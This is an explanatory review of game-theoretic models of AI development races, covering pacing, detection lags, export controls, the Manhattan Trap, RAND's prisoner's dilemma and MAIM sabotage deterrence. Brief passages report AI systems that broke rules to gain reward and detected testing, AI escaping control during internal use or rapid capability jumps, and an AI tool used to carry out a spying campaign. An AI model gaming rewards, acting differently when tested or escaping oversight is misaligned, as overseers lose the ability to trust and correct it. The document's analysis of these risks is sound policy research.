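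The upper cut-off is (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.0 in the example. It applies to a leader whose rival will keep racing whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth in its own profit and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The harm done by the rival, β, does not affect this choice because the leader suffers it either way. If the hazard is above the upper cut-off, the leader gains by slowing even though its rival won't, which leaves pacing as the only stable pattern.

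Between the two cut-offs, both patterns are stable. At a hazard of 0.9, the example is in this range.

When the hazard is constant, faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 would rule out the racing pattern. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can backfire because states may then deploy something more dangerous. Here faster safety progress has the opposite effect, because companies that pace can advance as fast as safety does and so give up less. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above safety, some risks are still low enough to keep racing stable, however close *g* comes to 1.

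### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a company that has a small lead. Its capability is 0.20, exactly at the safety level, and its rival's is 0.10. If both race, the leader's profits are worth 0.3448. Suppose instead that the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while its rival continues at 1. The 0.10 gap in capability closes after 0.2 units of time. Until then there is no risk, and the leader's profit stays flat because the gain from its own progress (2 × 0.5) equals the loss from its rival's (1 × 1).

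That safe interval is worth 0.150. Whether slowing was wise depends on what the rival does when it draws level. If the rival keeps racing, the former leader has to race too, and the rest of its profits are worth 0.345, or 0.189 after discounting for the delay. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once. If the rival instead begins to pace, the total is about 0.370.

By slowing down, the leader thus loses about 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains about 0.025 if the rival slows too. On these numbers, slowing is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will follow. A leader who is certain that the rival will race has no reason to slow, and neither does the rival if it expects the leader to race.

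Pacing sustains itself in a similar way. If one of two pacing companies speeds up and the other sees it at once, the other speeds up too. The first company gains no useful lead, and its value falls from 0.40 to 0.345. The threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing under many other profit formulas, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off and each company always values joint pacing at least as highly as a joint race.

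This is an assurance game played over time, and some executives describe their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper with a different model, quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither committed to anything by saying this, so their statements are only weak evidence that the companies' incentives lie in the middle range.

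Even companies that expect restraint from each other may start too late. Suppose they are equally capable but already above the safety level, with a constant hazard of 0.9. To reach safety, they have to pause until it catches up, forgoing growth while still running the risk. With the example's numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if they are less than about 0.06 units of capability above the safety level, a gap that safety closes in about 0.12 units of time. If the gap is larger, both prefer to race, although they would have kept pace with safety if they had begun at the safety level.

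### Progress that a rival cannot see

Companies often use a model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, *L*, and produces neither profit nor risk until it is deployed. Under this assumption, a company can race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival finds out and begins to race, the first company has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps.

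With a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first term covers the period before the rival finds out. The cheat's profit grows at 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the net discount rate is 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. The second term covers the open race that follows. Profits then grow at 1, and the net discount rate is 2.9.

Cheating is worth 0.345, the value of an ordinary race, if the rival notices at once, and 0.417 if it never notices. Pacing is worth 0.40, and cheating reaches that value when the lag before the rival notices, *L*, is about 0.61. The threat of a race deters cheating when the lag is below this detection limit, *L*\*, but above it each company would cheat even if it expected the other to be honest.

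The same calculation for other constant hazards gives the following limits. Mutual pacing is worth 0.40 in every row.

| Hazard | Value of mutual racing | Stable patterns when progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | Both | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | Both | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | Both | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | Pacing | No limit |

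Transparency matters most in the middle rows, where companies see enough danger for transparency to make pacing possible, but not so much that each would pace anyway. In these rows, the permissible lag falls from 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9 to 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6.

The figure of 0.61 is in the model's units of time, not months. At a discount rate of 3, a company values a profit one unit away at only 5% of the same profit today, so a unit is a long time. The useful result is that a limit exists and depends on the danger. Two companies that start level can still end up racing at any detection lag, however short, if each expects the other to race.

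Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models. A secret race is harmless while it lasts if hidden models carry no risk until release, but that assumption deserves more doubt because an AI system might escape its developers' control during internal use. This would make cheating more dangerous for the company doing it and so give it more reason to keep pacing, but a disaster could also happen before anyone detected the race.

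### Why openness looked dangerous before

This case for openness seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. The findings differ because the Armstrong model is what Bova and colleagues call a static game, in which teams have no later chance to reward rivals for restraint or punish them for taking risks.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that each company watches the other continuously and can respond to every change in its speed. Both companies start from the same position and have the same top speed, so neither can discover that its rival is unexpectedly strong. Openness can therefore reveal only that a rival has stopped pacing. This makes openness look better than it probably would be in practice, where an inspection might also reveal that a rival has found a better method or is about to take the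 lead.

In the newer model, profits also change smoothly as one company pulls ahead, instead of going entirely to the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead matters a great deal. Openness therefore seems most useful when rivals can respond quickly, a small lead is not decisive, and the information shows whether each is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how to go faster.

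### If one company doubts the danger

Unlike the two companies in the model, real developers neither know the hazard nor agree about it, and disagreement alone can end mutual restraint.

Suppose neither company has a lead, and one believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other 0.4. By the sceptic's estimate, mutual racing is worth 0.417 and mutual pacing 0.40, so the sceptic races. The worried company can't lower the risk by slowing alone, because the sceptic's system would then be the most capable and would determine the hazard for both. It therefore races too, although it would have preferred to pace. If the worried company had a lead and put the hazard above 1.0, it would slow down until the sceptic caught up.

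Evidence about the danger can therefore matter more than a promise. If the sceptic raised its estimate of the danger from 0.4 to 0.6, pacing would become possible without any change in technology or profits. But the sceptic would still be tempted to cheat unless it knew that its secret racing would be discovered within 0.09 units of time.

A company may also be unsure whether its rival is a sceptic. *Racing to Ruin* models a similar doubt, in which the rival may be rational or may be a type that never stops developing. Each rational company decides when to stop for good, and after stopping it keeps earning from what it has built. The risk lasts only as long as at least one company is still developing. A company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

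In the paper's main example, a safe joint stop is worth 10 times current profit and an endless race only 1.18 times. The result depends on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational. With an average delay of two units of time, the formulas give three ranges:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational companies may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects.
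- Above 17%, endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50%, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the example makes racing so much worse than stopping. With a smaller difference, companies would need more trust.

In this model, a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse among rivals who barely trust each other. If two companies each see an 8% chance that the other is rational, and detecting that a rival has stopped takes three units of time on average, both can stop at the same moment. If detection takes one unit, each loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes half a unit, stopping becomes possible again, because a company that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

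### More companies, slower safety and unequal losses

The two-company assumption makes restraint look easier than it is. In the model, risk depends on whichever company is furthest ahead, so if four of five companies slow down, the fifth can cancel their effort by continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh note in the earlier paper that perfect visibility can still help with more than two companies. If the last company still developing would choose to stop, the one before it can stop knowing that the last will follow, and so on back to the first. This works only if every company sees every stop and trusts the others' reasoning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, however, finds that above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average.

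The model also assumes that no company pays for safety progress and that slowing down doesn't change it. If pacing freed researchers and computers for safety work, *g* would rise and pacing would become more attractive. But safety researchers may need to study the newest models, in which case slower development would also slow safety progress. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing in the example remains stable as long as *g* is at least 0.1, a fifth of its original value. That leaves some room for error, but nobody has measured *g* for real AI. Companies that disagree about *g* would also disagree about whether they had passed the safety level.

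The companies in the model care only about their own profits, so those profits are all they lose in a disaster. At a constant hazard of 0.4 they choose to race, although the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 33%. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to other people. If they ignore that harm, even a cooperative outcome may be unsafe. The paper describes an equilibrium in which companies that are patient enough take turns racing, and both earn more than they would by pacing, with some risk of disaster.

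The two companies also lose equally in a disaster, which might seem to guarantee a common interest in avoiding one. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that an equally shared loss deters nobody. Two players are about to deploy an AGI that would be worth 20 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deployment costs 10, the system works safely with a probability of 80%, and a disaster would cost each player 50. These numbers are only an illustration, but they follow Tan's formulas:

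| Player | Expected prize | Expected loss from disaster | Cost of deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys first | 16 | −10 | −10 | −4 |
| Waits while the rival deploys | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Both players expect to lose, yet each would rather deploy than watch the other do it. If the loss from a disaster were 100 instead of 50, the totals would be −14 and −20, and deploying first would still be better by 6. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players prefer to deploy even though they expect to lose. In this illustration it runs from 12.5 to 25, and a larger loss from disaster widens it.

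In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, greater danger favours restraint, because Fudenberg and Koh let both companies hold back for as long as each sees the other doing so. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting prevents nothing. Tan therefore expects a serious accident short of catastrophe to leave the race unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an accident could move two companies from racing to pacing if it raised both their estimates of the hazard, though it would probably have to happen before either company thought its rival was about to deploy.

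Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. Suppose a player in the same illustration believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival win then carries an extra expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the smallest prize for which the player would deploy first falls from 12.5 to 6.25. The worse the player thinks a disaster would be, the sooner it deploys. If each player believes its own system is the safer one, both hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

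### A paid matchmaker

In these models, developers need some trust in their rivals, or at least good information about them, to hold back. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme that doesn't require anyone to slow down. A neutral body would find companies that could gain by sharing computing power, data or design ideas. It would arrange the deal and spend its fee on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kapelko uses Tan's model, in which enough of this research makes deployment so safe that the suicide region disappears.

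Companies would join the scheme only if they gained from it. Suppose a deal would add 20 to two companies' combined value. They would gain 4 each if arranging it themselves cost 12, but 7 each if the matchmaker arranged it for a total fee of 6. Kapelko expects few companies to secretly bypass the matchmaker, since those caught would lose access to future deals.

The deals would also speed up the race, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration (a Pigouvian tax). This seems to conflict with voluntary membership, because in Kapelko's formula the fee rises in proportion to the cost of a disaster, while the gain from a deal does not. Suppose the companies' value grows by 10% a year and five years of safety research give a 63% chance of safe deployment. If a disaster would cost as much as one company is worth, the fee is about 74% of the gain. If it would cost ten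 times as much, the fee is more than seven times the gain and nobody joins. Kapelko assumes that the gain far exceeds "any reasonable fee", but a fee that matches the harm is unlikely to be reasonable when a disaster would cost the most.

The scheme can also fail because the research it funds on understanding AI systems may help companies build stronger ones. Kapelko calculates the share of such spillover above which no number of deals lets safety catch up before someone deploys. Under stricter assumptions, a very large number of deals makes things worse even if the spillover is small. The matchmaker would have to measure how each grant affects capabilities, and no accepted method exists for some kinds of research. Kapelko also doubts that American and Chinese government programmes would trade with each other through such a body, given export controls and the politics on both sides.

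## Whether one country or company should pull ahead alone

The export controls that would hinder deals between American and Chinese AI programmes are a deliberate policy. Their supporters think the world is safer with one country or one careful company far ahead than with rivals who stay level and try to restrain one another.

### The case for a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first full statement of this view in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, to give its first owner military dominance, and wanted the United States to build it before China. Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would help with safety, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk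 of an AI Race*, 2026). A country two years ahead, for example, could stop for a year of safety work at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. It could then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. The Armstrong model, in which a longer lead allows more precautions, supports the first part of this plan.

Having fewer developers also means fewer chances of error or theft. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer. Developers also differ in caution, and the least careful may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several led by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the number of developers matters less than how each behaves. A single project that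 hurried and ran a 25% risk would be more dangerous than those five developers combined.

Finally, a rival might misuse the technology. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in December 2025, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Chhabra cited mass surveillance in Xinjiang as an example of China's government using AI against freedom, and added that leading Chinese developers don't usually publish tests for misaligned goals. A rival might also cheat on an agreement to slow down. If superintelligence brings lasting dominance, a country that kept its word could not punish the cheater later.

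Chhabra's main example of misuse is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. Because the attackers used an American model, the case supports tighter control over who can use models more than it supports a longer lead in building them.

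### Barriers to chips and models

Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. China is strong in other resources. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. But by Chhabra's figures, the best American-designed AI chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers make roughly a hundred times as many of them.

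In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Chhabra considers the limits on machines the more durable barrier, because people can smuggle and stockpile finished chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and China can't legally buy them.

The limits on chip exports have been less steady. In December 2025 Chhabra praised the US government for refusing to export Nvidia's Blackwell chips and urged it to hold back the slightly weaker H200 too. The government has since allowed H200 sales to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race.

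Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting computing power through the cloud, reaching American models through foreign subsidiaries, or training their own models to imitate American ones. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in China or other restricted countries from using its services, wherever those companies operate. Chhabra asked Congress to consider similar limits for the whole industry. Anthropic says it put security ahead of near-term profit, but it also competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back.

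China drafted its own controls on AI exports in October 2026. If it adopts them, the two countries will move closer to the mutual technology controls of the nuclear arms race, which Rendall and colleagues did not yet see in AI.

The American barriers have not produced the long lead that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. China's best downloadable model was 93 days behind in December 2026, so a pause of much more than three months could erase the lead. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, as Chhabra suggests, and it may be larger among unreleased models. But even a strategy of beating China requires some cooperation at home, because three American companies share the lead. If Anthropic alone stopped for two months of safety work, OpenAI and Google could pass it. To use the national lead for safety work, the government would have to restrain all three, or they would have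 to agree among themselves.

### Whether the leader would slow down

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country that had raced to get ahead would use its lead well. They draw on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Tests show when the frontier is about to pass the safety range, but this warning is of little use if the developer is unwilling or unable to hold back. Racing makes developers less likely to hold back, so it reduces the value of such tests, which make up much of today's safety research.

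Racing also leaves less time for that research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need the newest models, both to study and as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work, but reply that many of the remedies are social. Better models can't by themselves produce a treaty that gives the loser of the race less reason to go to war, and legislatures need time to debate new laws.

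There is some evidence that developers don't always spend what they promise on safety. OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it never kept the promise. OpenAI had close competitors at the time, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer with a two-year lead would behave. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the American government, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment.

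### Whether winning would be decisive

The strongest reason to accept the dangers of a race is that the loser might never recover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether coming first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They picture AI progress as a series of levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the winner would need a long lead to gain that advantage.

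A lead held by one country or company would be hard to keep. Followers can copy what the leader has done, while the leader may gain less from each further increase in computing power. Rivals can also steal the model itself. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

The leader would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a nuclear state can deter an attacker even in a war the state would lose, because the attacker won't risk losing a major city. AI would have to remove that threat, perhaps by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or making missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if superintelligence directed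 them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a state could still be quick to fire in a crisis if it wrongly feared losing its weapons.

The main argument on the other side is that AI could take over AI research. Each generation would build a better one, a process often called an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months could quickly become enormous. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get so far ahead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that months would be enough if one side automated its research first. Both sides accept that today's gap is small, so its size can't settle their disagreement about what would happen next.

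If winning is not decisive, a country can survive second place and try to catch up, so it has much less reason to accept a risk of catastrophe. It would still have ordinary reasons to want a lead, including trade, military strength and influence over how other countries use AI. Much of Chhabra's testimony is about these reasons.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman accept two beliefs behind such plans: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that if both are true, racing defeats its own purpose, because the country that races must get past three dangers in turn.

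The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, buildings and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no lead to use for safety work. Good security would stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the work, but would also give it more reason to attack.

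If an American project would be too large to hide from China, a similar Chinese project would be hard to hide from the United States, which is a reason to worry less about China secretly cheating on an agreement. Someone who still expects China to cheat undetected can't easily assume that the United States could race ahead without China noticing.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, bombing might not end a programme, and it is hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over computers that seem harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion could persuade a government that it had little time left to act.

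A country that escaped war could still lose control of its AI. To dominate every rival, a system would have to outclass their armies and their best AI, so its abilities would probably have to improve very quickly. Control is hardest during such rapid improvement, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and researchers have little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the assumption behind racing, if true, makes it more likely. They also argue that a system able to defeat the world's armies could defeat the army of the country that built it.

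Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems in 2026 knowingly broke rules to get a reward and could often tell when someone was testing them. Those systems were far weaker than superintelligence, so their behavior is only indirect evidence about a sudden jump to that level.

A leader might try to avoid the danger by making the jump in capability slowly, and a long lead would help most with this. But a slow jump gives rivals time to steal the model, catch up or attack. A fast jump avoids those problems but leaves less time to keep the system under control. The argument for a safety lead is therefore strongest when the leader can go slowly and its rivals can't respond, which may be true in only a few cases.

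The last danger is to freedom at home. If superintelligence can overpower other countries, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own. They might be a company's executives, the head of a government project or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would make a coup by such people far more likely to succeed. A race makes outside control harder because the work is fast and secret, and legislators and the public have no part in it. One safeguard would be an AI that refuses unlawful orders. But someone would have to decide in advance which orders it should refuse, and a secret project is poorly suited to making that decision. A joint international project would also give a few people great power, though governments could at least watch one another.

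These objections can't simply be added together, because Katzke and Futerman's warnings about war and a coup are most serious if superintelligence is decisive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly argue that it won't be. The race is extremely dangerous if superintelligence is decisive, and less dangerous but also less rewarding if it isn't. Racing looks unattractive in both cases, but neither rules out a country seeking a modest lead if it is willing to stop. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological advantage over China from a race to superintelligence.

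### Whether the rival is racing

The remaining reason to race is that the other side will do so anyway. Chhabra cites an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told China's leadership to "firmly seize the initiative in AI" and admitted that the country was behind in key technologies. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Both can be true, since a government can want to lead in AI, especially in factories and exports, without racing to build superintelligence. China might also hide a superintelligence project, although the project's size would make that difficult.

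Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races because it expects a rival to race could prompt that rival to do so. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they think such certainty is unrealistic.

The belief can still start a race between governments that care only about survival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore chooses the 10% risk, even though that is a risk to all of humanity. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the choice. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials would reason this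 way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

### What a government would have to believe

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, uses a model to show how much each of these beliefs matters. It assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each country chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that finishes first gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control.

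Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%. By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so this improvement is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows one country's payoff when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 40.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
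| Normal pace | Normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Normal pace | 74 | 44 |
| Normal pace | Accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 20 |

With a cost of 10, the country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With a cost of 40, a country whose rival keeps to the normal pace gets 60 by doing the same and only 44 by accelerating. This is an assurance game. The change comes when the cost equals 24, or in general when

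*c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

People who disagree about racing largely disagree about the terms in this formula. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage thinks *A* is much larger than *B*. If second place were worth 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall from 24 to 6, and a cost of 10 would make restraint stable. Someone who expects rivals to steal or copy the leader's work thinks acceleration does little to improve the chance of winning. If *x* were 45%, the gain would be only 4. Someone who fears war or loss of control thinks *c* is higher.

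Even when the cost *c* is high, the normal pace is the better choice in this example only if the chance that the rival will also keep to it is above 24/*c*. That threshold is 60% when *c* is 40 and 24% when *c* is 100. Better ways of checking on a rival can therefore matter as much as better evidence of danger.

In the model, a country has no reason to hold back against a rival that is certain to accelerate, however great the damage. Accelerating in reply is always better by 24 in the table. This follows from the assumption that a second reckless country adds no damage. If it raised the damage from 40 to 70, accelerating in reply would give −10, worse than the −4 from keeping to the normal pace. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that could change their results. The model also leaves out any benefit to both countries from getting AGI sooner, such as earlier cures for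 disease, which makes joint restraint look better than some supporters of racing would accept.

In a second version, AGI may arrive in any of many rounds, and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint can then be stable even at a cost of 10, provided that a careful country earns more before AGI arrives than one that accelerates alone. The careful country has to earn only about 1.6 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 14 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint would therefore be easier while AGI still seemed distant. It is unclear why caution would earn more, though a reckless country might suffer accidents or lose customers. If countries can also punish cheating by accelerating permanently, and AGI is distant enough, restraint can be stable as long as both earn more when both are careful than when both accelerate.

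### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that neither trusts its rival nor wants to race could threaten to wreck the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. Tan expresses the difference from an AI race as a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

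(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*,

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. With a cost of 10, damage of 50 and an 80% chance of success, the prize has to be worth 25. If the chance of success is only 10%, it has to be worth 550. Greater damage raises the figure further. In Tan's AGI race, by contrast, the prospect of a worse disaster deters nobody, and the loser has no way to strike back.

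MAIM moves the threat to an earlier stage. States spy on one another's AI projects, and if a project looks like a bid for dominance, rival states try to disable it. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects to be stopped this way, all have a reason to hold back.

The projects must therefore stay visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are vulnerable now, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. States would also have to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, and fully automated AI research is one that the two suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid heavily protecting their data centres, since a rival might take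 that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, just as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope. The payoffs in the table support this objection. Suppose the shared cost is 10, and sabotage works 80% of the time, returning both countries to the 60 they would get at the normal pace. Accelerating is then worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 74 = 62.8, which is still better than 60. An extra loss of more than 3.5 from each successful attack would deter acceleration. Hendrycks and Khoja name possible extra losses, including the expense of protecting the project and the prospect of harsher attacks. But if sabotage worked only 20% of the time, the extra loss would have to exceed 56, so whether the threat deters acceleration depends heavily on how likely sabotage is to work.

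It also depends on watching the right signs of progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Spies can also miss real progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with its R1 model, which owed much to better algorithms that don't show up in a count of chips or buildings. Spies who get close enough to judge a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods, so the rival has a strong reason to keep them out.

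States may also have little time to intervene. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, identifies a key assumption of MAIM: that states can detect and stop progress at some level before anyone builds AI smarter than people. Its author, David Abecassis, argues that automated research could get from the agreed line to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years, and suggest that states could choose an earlier line if it proved faster.

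Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the balance to become less stable. If AI makes computer systems much harder to break into, states may have only missiles left to threaten with, and a mistaken report about one data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. A government that doesn't know or believe in the rules could also break them without expecting an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an unrestrained race would create most of these dangers anyway, and that MAIM would add warnings and communication. That is a good answer if the alternative is such a race, but a weaker one if both sides could instead make an agreement they can check, because that would give them less reason to attack.

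Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to agreements of that kind, and some plans attach a threat of force to a treaty from the start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could at best delay dangerous AI. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work on smaller and more scattered computers, which would be harder for a rival to detect and destroy.

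## Risks that cooperation itself creates

An agreement that rivals can check would not depend on threats of sabotage, but it would create its own risks. Cooperation can help a rival build stronger AI, leave those who comply vulnerable to those who cheat, and shield established companies from competition. It can also spread one mistake to everyone and delay the benefits of better AI.

### Safety work that strengthens a rival

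Capability leakage happens when shared safety work or an inspection also helps a rival build stronger AI. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers like the ones people rated highly. This makes models both better behaved and more useful, so a country that taught the method to a rival for safety reasons would also improve the rival's products.

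Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of joint safety research:

- It may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It may help one rival more than the other, which worries the leading country most.
- It may reveal other secrets. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks, for instance, researchers may need to know the networks' weak points.
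- It may let a partner do deliberate harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then judged four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Judgement | Example of shared work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Safer | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security |
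| Protocols | Safer | Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Less safe | Building a shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use the cluster to develop harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Less safe | Testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks | Methods that bring out a model's full ability may also help a rival improve its own |

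Verification is safer mainly because it confirms a claim the developer has already made and need not reveal anything new about the system. The parties can also limit what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly over one another's territory but limits their sensors to an agreed resolution. Protocols are safer because they contain mostly common knowledge.

Testers have to bring out a model's best performance to find the worst it can do, so sharing their evaluation methods can also show others how to make models more capable. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

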